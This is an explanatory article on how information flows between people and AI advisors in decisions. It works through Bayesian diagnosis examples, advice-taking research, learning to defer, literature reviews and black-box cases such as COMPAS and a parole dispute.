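# Human-AI collaboration in decision making: one-directional, bi-directional and fully collaborative models

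## A person, an AI advisor and a decision

In human-AI collaboration in decision making, a person makes a decision with the help of an AI system, instead of deciding alone or leaving the decision to the system. For example, a doctor may read a scan alongside a program's risk score, or a judge setting bail may look at a predicted chance of rearrest. Researchers study this collaboration largely because the person and the AI tend to have different evidence. The program draws on many past records, while the doctor has met the patient. Whether the two decide better together than either would alone depends a good deal on how information passes between them. It may go only from the AI to the person (the one-directional model), pass both ways (bi-directional), or go back and forth until they reach a decision together (fully collaborative).

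### From case to result

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, describe the common situation as a cycle of four steps: a case arrives, the AI recommends an action (possibly a mistaken one), the person decides, and a result comes back. The result depends on the action taken, what the best action would have been, and costs such as the time spent. In their example, a doctor chooses which patients to enrol in an expensive support programme after discharge, helped by a system that predicts who will soon be back in hospital. Over many cycles, the doctor forms a mental model of where she can trust the system and where it tends to fail.

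Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) express much the same situation mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. Y is the true state of the world, such as whether the patient has the disease, and nobody can see it when the decision is made. H is the relevant information the person has observed, and A is the AI's signal. A decision rule δ maps (H, A) to a decision d, and a loss function L(Y, d) measures how bad d is given Y. A good arrangement makes the expected loss E[L(Y, δ(H, A))] small.

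The bodies of evidence H and A can overlap, as they do when the doctor and the AI have both seen the same blood test. Information that only one party has is private, and the other party cannot make up for lacking it by reasoning better. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses x for the features that the model can use and z for those that only the human has. If z matters to the answer, a model trained on x alone cannot recover the true probabilities given both x and z, however much data it has.

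### Who informs, who decides, and how often

Accounts of human-AI work often treat three separate questions as one: who sends information to whom, who has the final say, and how many messages pass before the decision. For example, *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) sorts arrangements into automation, augmentation and collaboration. Under augmentation, information flows from the AI to a human who is responsible for the decision. Collaboration is a sustained back-and-forth that leads to a decision. Moving from augmentation to collaboration therefore changes both the direction and the number of messages, and makes it less clear who decides. This may describe typical systems fairly, but it obscures other combinations that exist.

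Who has the final say does not determine how information passes between a person and an AI. Nalisnick and colleagues distinguish three arrangements that place authority differently: assistance, in which the human decides after seeing the model's output; combination, in which a voting rule or other formula merges two predictions; and delegation, in which a routing program assigns each case to the human or to the model. Assistance, as they define it, covers both a radiologist who consults an image classifier and a person who talks a problem through with a chatbot. The human decides in both cases, but the radiologist only receives the classifier's output, while the person and the chatbot exchange information. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge a case independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. The AI's judgment counts towards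 the outcome even though the first person never receives it as advice.

A long conversation with an AI advisor can look like a partnership even when the user does most of the repair work, so its length does not show who contributed what. *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* (2026) uses the term "weak collaboration" for sessions in which the user refines prompts, adds context and asks for revisions, but has to work out alone what went wrong and guide the system back to the task.

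### The judge-advisor system

Psychologists studied a closely related situation long before AI advisors were common. Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, introduced the judge-advisor system, in which one party, the judge, makes the decision and another, the advisor, gives an opinion that the judge may use or ignore. The advisor need not be a subordinate or an expert. The setting differs from a committee that has to agree because the judge alone decides.

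In the usual experiment the judge answers a question, sees the advisor's answer, and then gives a final one. If the answers are numbers, the experimenter can compute the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a person estimates a distance at 200 km, hears 300 km from an advisor and settles on 240 km, they have given the advice a weight of 0.4. This is close to the average across many experiments and lower than the 0.5 of a simple average of the two estimates. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that how much people discount advice varies with their prior knowledge and uncertainty, the advisor's perceived expertise and the stakes.

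Research on AI advice has adopted the design almost unchanged. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of an individual, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation in ordinary language, and predicted again. Comparing a participant's first and second predictions shows how much they relied on the AI.

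*A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023), which covers 143 empirical articles, shows the limits of this design. Laboratory participants normally have no say in whether they receive advice, decide within minutes, and get their advice from an anonymous stranger. In organisations, people seeking advice usually know their advisors or deal with them directly, and a decision may take months. The standard experiment studies a single message from advisor to judge, so its results apply directly to AI advice given in that form, but only loosely to a conversation in which the judge can reply.

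### A doctor, a shared test and two private clues

An invented case shows how shared and private information affect the odds of a diagnosis. A doctor will treat a patient if the chance of a disease exceeds 80%. Before anyone looks at the evidence, the chance is 10%. A lab result available to both the doctor and the AI multiplies the odds of disease by 6. A bedside sign that only the doctor has seen multiplies them by 2, and a pattern in old records that only the AI has detected multiplies them by 1.5.

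Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, and an 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1. The multipliers are likelihood ratios. For a positive test, *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* defines the ratio as the probability of a positive result in a person who has the disease, divided by its probability in a person who does not. A ratio of 1 means the result does not change the odds. *Bayesian Diagnosis of Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* points out that one has to convert a probability to odds before multiplying by a likelihood ratio, then convert the product back by dividing the odds by one plus the odds. Multiplying the 10% itself by all three ratios would give an impossible chance of 180%.

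| Judgment | Evidence used | Odds of disease | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any finding | None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| AI alone | Lab result, record pattern | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| Doctor alone | Lab result, bedside sign | 12 to 9 | 57% |
| Correct pooling | All three, each once | 18 to 9 | 67% |

Some readers will find counts of patients easier to follow than odds. Among 1,000 such patients, 100 are sick and 900 are healthy. If the lab result turns up in 60% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, a ratio of 6, then 60 sick patients and 90 healthy ones have it. If 40% of those sick patients and 20% of those healthy ones also show the bedside sign, 24 and 18 remain, and 24 out of 42 is the doctor's 57%. If the record pattern then occurs in 75% of the remaining sick patients and 50% of the remaining healthy ones, 18 and 9 are left, so two in three are sick. The calculation is valid because the findings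 are independent of one another given the disease state. Among the sick, for example, patients with the lab result are as likely as any others to show the sign, and the same holds among the healthy.

The pooled answer is higher than both of the answers that went into it, which surprises people who think of advice as something to meet halfway. A doctor at 57% who hears "50%" from the AI should move up to 67%, because the AI's estimate includes a clue in favour of disease that she did not have. To work this out, she must know that the AI's even odds already include the starting odds and the lab result. Dividing both out leaves a factor of 1.5, which she can apply to her own odds. If she instead takes the AI's whole assessment as fresh evidence, she counts the lab result twice. On the psychologists' measure, her correct revision would have a weight of about −1.3, but experimenters commonly record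 negative weights as zero, as if she had ignored the advice.

The doctor holds off treating this patient whether the probability of disease is 50%, 57% or 67%, because the threshold for treatment is 80%. That threshold implies a judgment that treating a healthy patient is four times as bad as leaving a sick one untreated, since the two expected losses are equal when the odds of disease are 4 to 1. In other cases, pooling can change the decision. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand, with a doctor and an AI who each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy, using independent evidence. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, while flags from both raise it to 83.1%.

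All of this assumes that the doctor knows how far to trust the AI's output and what evidence it is based on. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) studies decision makers who lack this knowledge. Someone who knows exactly how the AI's predictions relate to the truth gains from any signal that adds to the information she already has, but someone unsure of that relation may be able to rely on a gain in far fewer cases.

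### Calibration, reliance and complementarity

Probabilities are calibrated if they match frequencies. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* explains that roughly seven in ten of the patients to whom a calibrated system assigns a 70% risk should go on to have the outcome. Nalisnick and colleagues define calibration as always relative to some way of grouping cases, so the number given for a case must equal the average rate in its group. A program that assigned 10% to every patient in the example would be calibrated, with the whole population as its one group, but it would be useless. The 50%, 57% and 67% are also calibrated, and they describe the same patient as a member of different groups.

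According to *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025), an agent choosing an action can treat calibrated predictions as if they were the best possible ones, even though calibration is a weaker property. But this applies to an agent who acts on the prediction alone. A doctor who has also observed a sign at the bedside has more information, so a calibrated 50% is only a starting point for her.

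Reliance means following the AI in practice. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from trust, which is a psychological state. A person can rely on a system because it has performed consistently, without understanding how it works. Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) adopts a narrow sense of reliance, in which the final answer is always either the person's own or the AI's. The doctor's 67% is neither, so using advice well must involve more than choosing well between two answers.

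Complementarity is the stronger achievement in which the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. Ferrario and colleagues state it as a comparison of errors over a set of cases: the team's loss must be lower than the smaller of the two individual losses. A formula in *Beyond AI advice* shows how demanding this is for yes-or-no questions. Let the person be right with probability p and the AI with probability q, independently of each other. Let h be the share of correct advice that the person accepts after a wrong first answer, and f the share of wrong advice that she accepts after a right one. Then

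team accuracy = pq + p(1 − q)(1 − f) + (1 − p)qh

Suppose that the person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and f is 30%. If she accepts half of the correct advice that she needs, the team reaches 77.8%, which is better than she does alone but worse than the AI. If she accepts 60% of it, the team reaches 80.2% and narrowly achieves complementarity. Complementarity can be measured only once the true answers are known, so it cannot help a doctor decide whether to follow the AI's advice on a current patient. A team of two poor judges can also achieve it and still perform poorly, as long as they do better together than either does alone.

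### Black boxes, interpretable models and explanations

A black box is a system whose outputs a user can see but whose way of producing them she cannot follow. According to Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, this can happen because the function is too complicated for any human to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict rearrest, is a black box for the second reason. Afroogh and colleagues stress that opacity also depends on who is looking, since developers, specialists in the field and lay users can each fail to understand different things about the same system.

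An interpretable model is built to be simple or structured enough for a person to follow how the inputs produce the output. Rudin's example is a list of three if-then rules about age and past crimes, which by her account predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. In the medical case, an AI that multiplied the starting odds by 6 and by 1.5 would be interpretable if it displayed those factors, but a black box to the doctor if it showed only "50%".

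The field has no settled usage for the word "explanation". Here it means any information offered to account for an AI output, whether or not it describes how the output really came about. Many explanations come from a second, simpler model fitted to imitate the first. Rudin shows that the two models can rely on different information. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in American data, so an imitation that uses race can reproduce most predictions of a model that never uses it. The imitation would then attribute a defendant's score to race, misinforming a judge about the original model even though it predicted nearly all of that model's scores correctly.

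## The three models and the borders between them

In the one-directional model, the AI gives the person its output, with or without reasons, and nothing the person knows or thinks about the case reaches the AI before the decision. In the bi-directional model, the person can also give the AI facts, questions or corrections about the case, and the AI can change its output in response before the person decides. In the fully collaborative model, the person and the AI both revise their answers through repeated exchange, and the decision results from that exchange, even if the person keeps formal authority.

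The doctor who sees the same lab result as the AI, plus a bedside sign that only she sees, could work in any of these ways. Under the one-directional model, the AI displays 50% and she has to work out the correct 67% herself. Under the bi-directional model, she enters the bedside sign, the AI doubles its odds and displays 67%, and she decides what to do with that number.

Suppose instead that the AI also shows the record pattern behind its estimate. The doctor replies that the pattern partly reflects how her hospital codes admissions, and the AI cuts the pattern's likelihood ratio from 1.5 to 1.2. It then flags the bedside sign as one that doctors often misread. She examines the patient again, finds the sign fainter than she thought, and cuts its ratio from 2 to 1.5. The odds are now 10.8 to 9, or 55%. This is full collaboration because each party changed the other's view and neither started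 with the final estimate.

No publication can clearly be credited with introducing these three labels, and they are best read as plain descriptions. Similar terms have other meanings elsewhere. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) uses "one-way" for older software that people simply controlled, so the direction is from human to machine. In *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022), "one-way" and "two-way" describe trust.

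### Two tests

Two tests separate the models. The influence test is whether the person's information or opinion about this case can change the AI's output before the decision. The revision test is whether the decision results from both parties revising their views in response to each other, or from one party using the other's message. An arrangement is one-directional if it fails the influence test, bi-directional if it passes only the influence test, and fully collaborative if it passes both. No arrangement can pass only the revision test, because an AI cannot revise its output in response to a person who cannot affect it.

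*Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* uses nearly the same two requirements, but applies them together to separate collaboration from augmentation. Collaboration requires communication in both directions, and each round must build on the last, with both parties adapting what they do. The paper therefore has no separate category for two-way exchanges that don't build in this way, which the bi-directional model describes.

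One can apply the influence test to a system by entering a new fact and checking whether the output can change. The revision test applies to a particular decision, so the same chatbot may support bi-directional exchange with one doctor and full collaboration with another. *Socioduality* (2026) offers a way to record such episodes as a chain of the person's first judgment, the AI's response, the person's next move and any further exchanges. The weight of advice then measures how far the person's judgment moved towards the AI's.

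An experimenter can also compute the same ratio for the AI. In the earlier distance example, the person settled on 240 km after seeing the advisor's estimate of 300 km. If the advisor were an AI that then revised its estimate to 285 km, it would have given the person's answer a weight of 0.25. Movement on both sides is a sign of mutual revision, although a chatbot that drifts towards whatever the user types would produce it too.

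Both tests assume a definite case and a definite moment of decision, which some work lacks. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (2026) notes that an AI's role can shift during a task, for example between coach and provocateur, and that some domains need fluid, interleaved communication instead of turns. In such work, people may make many small decisions along the way, and either test can give different answers for different decisions.

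### Four hard cases

A doctor types a patient's age, blood pressure and lab values into a risk calculator and reads off a percentage. It seems more sensible to call this one-directional advice with some data entry than bi-directional collaboration, because she has passed on none of her private information. A clerk or a link to the hospital's records could have supplied the same numbers, and the calculator has no field for the bedside sign. This does pass the influence test if the test is taken literally, since every number came from her.

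The calculator counts as bi-directional if it has a field for how strongly the clinician suspects the disease, or if she notices that the record lists a drug the patient no longer takes and corrects it. A field such as "patient looks unwell" is harder to classify. Only someone at the bedside can fill it in, which suggests that the form is bi-directional, but she can send only the kinds of information its designers anticipated. The tests do not specify how wide a range of input a system must accept to count as bi-directional.

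Asking a chatbot "why?" sends it a message but no fact about the patient. If the chatbot explains its estimate of 50% without changing it, the doctor has received more one-directional advice. "Why, when she has been on steroids for a month?" is different because it includes a fact that could change the estimate. A bare "why?" is still hard to classify, because the chatbot may change its recommendation in response to the doctor's apparent doubt, without gaining any evidence. That exchange passes the influence test because the test detects bad influence as well as good.

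A radiologist and a program might read a scan separately before a formula merges their scores. Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2024), in *A²C*, call this a human-AI ensemble and attribute its accuracy to errors that cancel out. It falls outside all three models because neither party can influence the other's reading and neither uses the other's message.

Merging the doctor's and the AI's estimates can still give a good answer. Averaging them gives only 54%, but a formula that counted their shared evidence only once would give the correct 67% without any discussion between them. The formula's designer would have to know what evidence the two share, and a conversation might be the easiest way to find out.

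Finally, a hospital may store every case in which a doctor overrules the AI and use those cases to retrain it months later. The influence test still gives a clear "no" for the current patient, even if the doctors' corrections eventually shape the model. *Deconstructing Human-AI Collaboration* (Holter and El-Assady, 2024) treats interaction, adaptation and agency as separate dimensions of a system, defining agency by who controls the process and who decides. A system can therefore adapt substantially over time and still give only one-directional advice on each case.

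The answer is less clear if the same patient comes back after the retraining, since the earlier override may now affect her estimate. It then depends on whether her two visits count as one case. Some systems also shorten the delay between a correction and its effect. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) describes models that consult a bank of stored rules or other items, which the user can inspect and correct without retraining. The exchange is bi-directional if the system recomputes today's answer after the correction, but today's advice remains one-directional if the correction helps only with the next patient.

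### Learning to defer

A system that learns to defer chooses, case by case, whether to answer or to hand the case to a person. Punzi and colleagues describe it as a pair of functions. A classifier f produces an answer for a case x, and a deferral policy ρ produces 1 if the case should go to the human and 0 if the machine should keep it. Training looks for the pair with the lowest total loss, where the loss on each case is

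[ρ(x) = 0] × (cost of the machine's error) + [ρ(x) = 1] × (cost of the human's error)

and each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if it does not.

An older method, learning to reject, assigns a fixed penalty to every abstention instead of estimating the human's error. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0.1 for an abstention, the machine abstains whenever its chance of error exceeds 10%. Learning to defer compares the machine's chance of error with the human's. If consulting the human carries no penalty, a system using this method keeps a case that the machine gets wrong 15% of the time and the human 30%, and hands over a case that the machine gets wrong 5% of the time and the human 1%. In Punzi and colleagues' running example of moderating an online forum, such a system would pass satirical messages to people, who are better at catching implied meanings.

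This comparison requires training on human answers as well as correct answers, and the human answers ideally come from the person who will later use the system. Those past answers shape the deferral policy, but the machine receives no information about what the person thinks of the current message, so learning to defer fails the influence test.

Learning to defer is hardly one-directional advice either. The machine decides alone on the cases it keeps, and Punzi, Setzu and colleagues object in *Towards synergistic Human-AI collaboration in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* that the expert has to accept those answers blindly. On the cases it hands over, the person may get no advice beyond the faint hint that the machine is predicted to do worse than they will. Learning to defer is better seen as a way of dividing up the work, which designers can combine with any of the three models. For instance,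 if the AI's prediction arrives with the deferred case, the person has one-directional advice on it.

### Where published schemes divide the field differently

Punzi and colleagues sort hybrid systems into human oversight, learning to abstain, and learning together, in order of increasing integration. Under oversight, the person can only accept or reject the machine's answer, whereas the one-directional model also lets them settle on a third answer. Learning to abstain, which covers both rejecting and deferring, comes second. Yet it can involve less communication than oversight, where the person at least sees the machine's answer, and Punzi and colleagues acknowledge that it adds little to the human's role.

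Learning together resembles full collaboration, in that humans and machines repeatedly show and correct each other's reasoning before a prediction emerges. But roughly half of the systems that Punzi and colleagues list under this heading take in human corrections during training. In their illustration, moderators adjust the importance of particular words so that the machine will flag future posts better. Like the hospital's stored override, the adjustment does not affect the current case. The survey also leaves out conversational agents, so its scheme gives little guidance on the kind of AI advisor that most people now use.

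Tariq and colleagues designed the A²C scheme for security operations centres, where analysts handle large numbers of alerts about network activity. A program called a rejector scores how closely each alert resembles its training data. If the score exceeds a threshold, a classifier handles the alert automatically; otherwise, the alert goes to a human expert, perhaps with some context (augmentation). An expert who still cannot resolve it starts a "collaborative exploration" with another AI component and ends it once the evidence is good enough.

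Automation matches none of the three models, because no person takes part in the decision. Augmentation fairly closely matches the one-directional model. Collaboration covers both the bi-directional and fully collaborative models. Many explorations would count only as bi-directional under the revision test, because an expert can question the AI until satisfied without the AI ever revising its conclusion.

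The modes of A²C are also stages that a single alert can pass through. In simulations on a set of small images, automation alone scored 37%, deferral to an expert 65%, and collaborative exploration up to 81%. On network-intrusion data, the corresponding figures were 33%, 35% and up to 96%. Automation was bound to do badly because the test data included categories that were missing from the classifier's training. The results show that extra stages can recover what earlier ones miss, if the experts and AI collaborators are as capable as the simulation assumes. Because the experts were simulated, the results provide no evidence about how well real analysts would do.

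*A Two-Phase Visualization System for Continuous Human-AI Collaboration in Sequelae Analysis* (2024) divides human-AI collaboration differently, into AI-assisted decisions, human-in-the-loop systems and joint action. Its human-in-the-loop group includes any human input that improves the AI's performance, even if the improvement comes too late for the case at hand. It describes research on joint action as mostly about who should do which task, which makes that research closer to learning to defer than to mutual revision.

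### How often each pattern occurs

Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, examined the set-ups that experimenters had built. They searched five databases for user studies published between 2013 and June 2023 in which people made complete decisions with AI help, on a screen or through a virtual agent. They excluded studies that used robots or only collected opinions about the advice. From 3,412 papers, after removing duplicates, they kept 105. Some of these compared several set-ups, so the review analysed 131 sequences of interaction and found seven recurring patterns. The last column below shows the results of applying the two tests to each pattern.

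| Pattern | What happens | Sequences | Place among the three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first assistance | The AI's answer appears together with the case | 67 | One-directional |
| AI-follow assistance | The person answers, then sees the AI's answer | 28 | One-directional |
| Request-driven assistance | The person has to request an answer or supporting information | 25 | Usually one-directional |
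| Secondary assistance | The AI supplies related information, such as a risk level, but no direct answer | 16 | One-directional |
| User-guided adjustments | The person changes the AI's inputs or corrects its output | 9 | Mixed |
| Delegation | The person or the AI hands the decision to the other | 9 | Outside all three |
| AI-guided dialogue | The AI requests details from the person, then gives an answer | 6 | Bi-directional |

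The counts add up to more than 131 because one sequence can contain several patterns. AI-first assistance appears in 51% of sequences and AI-follow assistance in 21%. These two patterns differ in when the person forms a judgment, which may matter considerably for the quality of the decision, but neither requires the person to share that judgment with the AI. Request-driven assistance lets the person control when she receives information, but it likewise may not let her add any.

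In four of the nine cases of user-guided adjustment, the person's feedback served only to improve the model later. In the other five, changing the inputs produced new outputs, but for exploration. For example, users could alter a defendant's details and watch the prediction of reoffending change. A judge who does this learns about the model but adds no information about the actual defendant, so on a strict reading even this kind of adjustment fails the influence test.

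Between 6 and 11 of the 131 sequences (5% to 8%) belong to the bi-directional model, depending on how one classifies such exploration. One of the six dialogues is from *Mitigating knowledge imbalance in AI-advised decision-making through collaborative user involvement* by Gomez, Unberath and Huang. Their system suggests attributes of a bird, the user decides which ones apply, and the system then proposes a category for the user to check.

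None of the seven patterns requires mutual revision, so full collaboration has no row in the table. Some instances of it may fall under the review's miscellaneous group, which includes a few studies of continuous interaction and one that averaged independent human and AI answers. Gomez and colleagues conclude that simple forms of collaboration dominate and that support for real interactivity is rare.

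That conclusion is about experiments and may not hold for the systems people use at work. Researchers probably favour AI-follow assistance because it lets them isolate the effect of advice, and 39 of the 105 papers used a simulated AI or a hidden human operator. The search also ended seven months after ChatGPT's release, too soon to find many studies of modern chatbots.

More recent reviews suggest the research has been slow to change. In *AI as Teammate or Tool?*, Samu, Khan and colleagues (2026) review 24 works from 2023 to 2025 and still find most AI systems passive, with fixed interfaces that researchers test in single sessions. Users of one program for finding themes in texts saw its AI as a tool rather than a collaborator, partly because the interaction was one-directional.

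Samu and colleagues also describe intensive-care clinicians who "negotiated" with an AI's treatment recommendations by adopting some parts and modifying others. This is still one-directional by the influence test, unless the modifications reach the system before the treatment is decided. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports that most research still examines a single piece of advice that the user accepts or overrides, although conversational agents can now answer objections, compare alternatives and restate their position. An agent can restate its position without revising it, so even a long conversation can fail the revision test. Neither work counts patterns as Gomez and colleagues did, so it is unclear how far chatbots have shifted the balance since 2023.

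## One-directional advice from a black box

In the set-ups that Gomez and colleagues found most often, the AI only has to produce an answer for each case. It does not need to give reasons or take in what the doctor knows, so a black box can do the job as well as any other system. Its developers can use whatever method predicts best, and can keep that method secret if they want to sell the system.

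The doctor can accept the answer, reject it, or weigh it against her own view. To weigh it correctly, she needs to know what evidence the AI used. In the earlier example, the AI's 50% should have moved her only from 57% to 67%, because it already included the lab result she had also seen. If the AI had reached 50% from old records alone, all its evidence would have been new to her, and the correct answer would have been 92%, well above her threshold for treatment. A black box shows "50%" in both cases, so she can't tell how far to change her estimate. Rudin describes the same problem with COMPAS scores in court. The scores do not depend on how serious the current crime is, so judges have to account for that themselves, and many may not know this.

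The doctor also cannot tell if the program has used another patient's blood pressure. If its answer surprises her, she cannot tell whether the program is wrong or has detected something she missed.

### Thompson's table

*One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera, 2022) reproduces a passage in which Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, illustrated this last difficulty with a chess program. Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, had used brute force to work out the endgame of king and queen against king and rook. At a computing congress in Toronto in 1977, he invited International Masters to take the queen and win against his program. They repeatedly failed. The program defended with moves they found bizarre, such as moving the rook away from its king. When they asked about its strategy, the only answer available was "It's in the table."

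Friedel (2018) explains in *How God plays chess* how Thompson built the table. A program lists all 1.9 million legal positions with these four pieces and gives a 0 to those in which one side is already checkmated. It then gives a 1 to every position from which a player can reach a 0. A position gets a 2 if every legal move from it leads to a 1, since the player to move cannot escape mate. The program continues this way until no more positions qualify. After half a day on a mainframe, it had numbered more than 1.7 million positions. The highest number was 61 half-moves, so the longest win takes 31 moves.

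Thompson hid nothing, and his method can be explained in a paragraph. Anyone could look up a position and play out the lines that prove a move correct. But nobody could get from the table a reason short enough to carry over to the next position. The table was too large to interpret, which made it a black box even though every entry was visible.

Players eventually found such reasons for themselves. Walter Browne, a former US champion, failed to beat the program within fifty moves in 1978, studied the endgame, and won a second game on the fiftieth move. Friedel recalls that Peter Leko, then 14, lost his advantage against the computer one evening, worked out the winning method in his head overnight, and played it flawlessly at breakfast. But a chess player can test an idea within minutes and without consequences, which a doctor or a parole board usually cannot do.

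The masters were playing against the table, but a player consulting it would do well to obey it blindly, because every entry is provably right. Michie was concerned about systems without that guarantee. He imagined two supervisors of an automated factory or defence system that suddenly does the equivalent of separating its king and rook. They have to decide whether it has malfunctioned, but it gives them no useful information. He concluded that a responsible design must make a system's decisions "not only scrutable but refutable".

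When a system outperforms its supervisors, a bizarre decision is poor evidence of a fault. Suppose, for illustration, that the system malfunctions in 1% of cases and that its malfunctions always look bizarre. If only 0.1% of its sound decisions look bizarre, a bizarre decision has a 91% chance of being a malfunction, and the supervisors should step in. If the system outperforms them by so much that 5% of its sound decisions look bizarre, the chance falls to 17%. They would then usually be wrong to intervene, though at a nuclear plant a 17% chance of a malfunction may be enough to justify it.

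### The parole score of Glenn Rodríguez

A wrong input is a more ordinary problem, but it can be just as hard to deal with from outside. Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society of New York City, described one case in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017). Glenn Rodríguez was 16 when police arrested him for his part in an armed robbery that left a man dead, and he was convicted of second-degree murder. Twenty-six years later, he had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction and had a job waiting for him, but in July 2016 the New York parole board refused to release him. The board cited his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct" among its significant concerns.

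For question 19, one of the inputs to that score, the evaluator judges whether the prisoner appears to have "notable disciplinary issues". Rodríguez's evaluator had ticked "yes". Rodríguez could see that this was wrong, but not whether it affected his score, because Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, kept the weight of each answer secret. So he compared results with other prisoners. One matched him on everything except question 19. When another was reassessed with only that answer changed, from "yes" to "no", his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale, though nobody knows how far Rodríguez's own score would have fallen.

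He complained, and in September 2016 the prison's rehabilitation coordinator agreed in writing that the answer should change. No new assessment followed, so he had the same score when he went back before the board in January 2017. This time the board granted him parole. He left prison in mid-May, according to the New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017).

Wexler wrote both articles, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Both rely largely on Rodríguez's account, although the longer one also quotes the board's decision and the coordinator's letter. Later retellings differ from her reporting. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites it for the statement that typographical errors may have kept people in prison for years longer. In the case Wexler describes, the error was an evaluator's answer to a question of opinion,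 and the two hearings were six months apart.

It is also uncertain how much the score influenced the first decision, since the board released Rodríguez six months later with the same score. Vera Institute of Justice's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* examined transcripts of 168 New York parole denials and found that in 85% of them the prisoner had a low risk score for violence and arrest. The sample contains only denials and is not representative, but it shows that the board can reject the program's advice.

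Secrecy made the error much harder to expose. With a published formula, Rodríguez could have shown in minutes how question 19 affected his score, instead of depending on prisoners who trusted him with their results. But secrecy does not explain why the prison failed to act once its own coordinator had accepted the mistake. She needed only to run the assessment again with the right answer. The advice was one-directional in that this correction never reached the program before the decision.

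### Rudin's argument

Rudin cites Wexler's reporting as part of a general case against black boxes in high-stakes decisions. She does not number her premises, but the argument comes to this:

- People must be able to check the output on which a high-stakes decision rests.
- A black box prevents them from checking it.
- Explanations added afterwards do not restore the ability to check, because they can misdescribe the model.
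- Interpretable models can be about as accurate as black boxes.

She concludes that organisations should use interpretable models instead. One policy she considers would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The policy would still permit a black box where no such model exists, so its effect depends largely on whether interpretable models can be as accurate as black boxes.

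### Trials in place of reasons

Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that patients benefit. Srinvasan and colleagues report that some experts apply the same argument to machine learning, and question why people must be able to check the reasoning of a program that has passed a similar test. Srinvasan and colleagues accept that some clinical settings may not need explanations, and give the example of ARDA, a Google tool that detects diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage caused by diabetes. Its developers trained it on labels from more than 100 clinicians and tested it in a clinical trial. It helps sort patients in places where one clinician may see thousands a day.

 

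The reply succeeds against the first premise in its general form. Rudin and colleagues accept part of the reply, saying that interpretability is probably unnecessary where humans can verify or modify the decision afterwards. Screening only partly fits that exemption, because a clinician who examines a flagged patient can correct a false alarm, but a patient whom the program wrongly clears may not be examined again for some time.

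The comparison with drugs also sets a high standard. Rudin and colleagues point to fertility clinics that use black boxes to help select embryos, although no randomised trial has tested those models. Even a trial supports a program only under similar conditions. Rudin describes a neural network for reading chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable" printed on some images, which indicated the type of machine, not the state of the patient's lungs. Such a program could do well in one hospital and badly in another with different equipment.

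Even a good trial shows only how often a program is right. It can justify a policy of following the program, but it does not help a doctor recognise the patients for whom the program is wrong. That may be enough in medicine, where the aim is better health across many patients. Rodríguez, however, complained that the evidence about him was false, and proof that COMPAS predicts well on average would not have resolved that complaint. The first premise is therefore much stronger where people have a right to contest a decision than where they mainly want an accurate one.

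### Checking from outside

People can check a black box to some extent without seeing inside it, although independent evidence of an error rarely reveals the cause. Rodríguez found the effect of question 19 by comparing inputs and outputs. During the 2018 Californian wildfires, Google displayed air-quality predictions from a company called BreezoMeter that rated dangerous air as good. People whose cars were covered in ash could tell that something was wrong, and other models disagreed with the predictions too, but outsiders could not find out why the predictions were wrong.

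An interpretable model does not guarantee correct inputs either, but people can see which ones to check. Rudin's three rules use only age, sex and the number of past offences. She contrasts this with the 130 or more factors in COMPAS, where typing errors in 1% of entries would leave more than half of all surveys with at least one error (73% for 130 entries). But equivant, formerly Northpointe, objects in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the survey's 137 items are not predictors in its risk score. If only ten were, about 10% of scores would include an error. Outsiders cannot easily check this while the formula is secret.

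For black boxes of this kind, disclosure is a simpler remedy than a new model. Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* that criminal courts should not privilege trade secrets at all. Her Washington Monthly article describes a compromise in which the defence can see the code but a court order forbids sharing it. The makers of STRmix, a DNA-analysis program, already allow this and claim 54% of the American market, which casts doubt on the idea that such companies need secrecy to survive.

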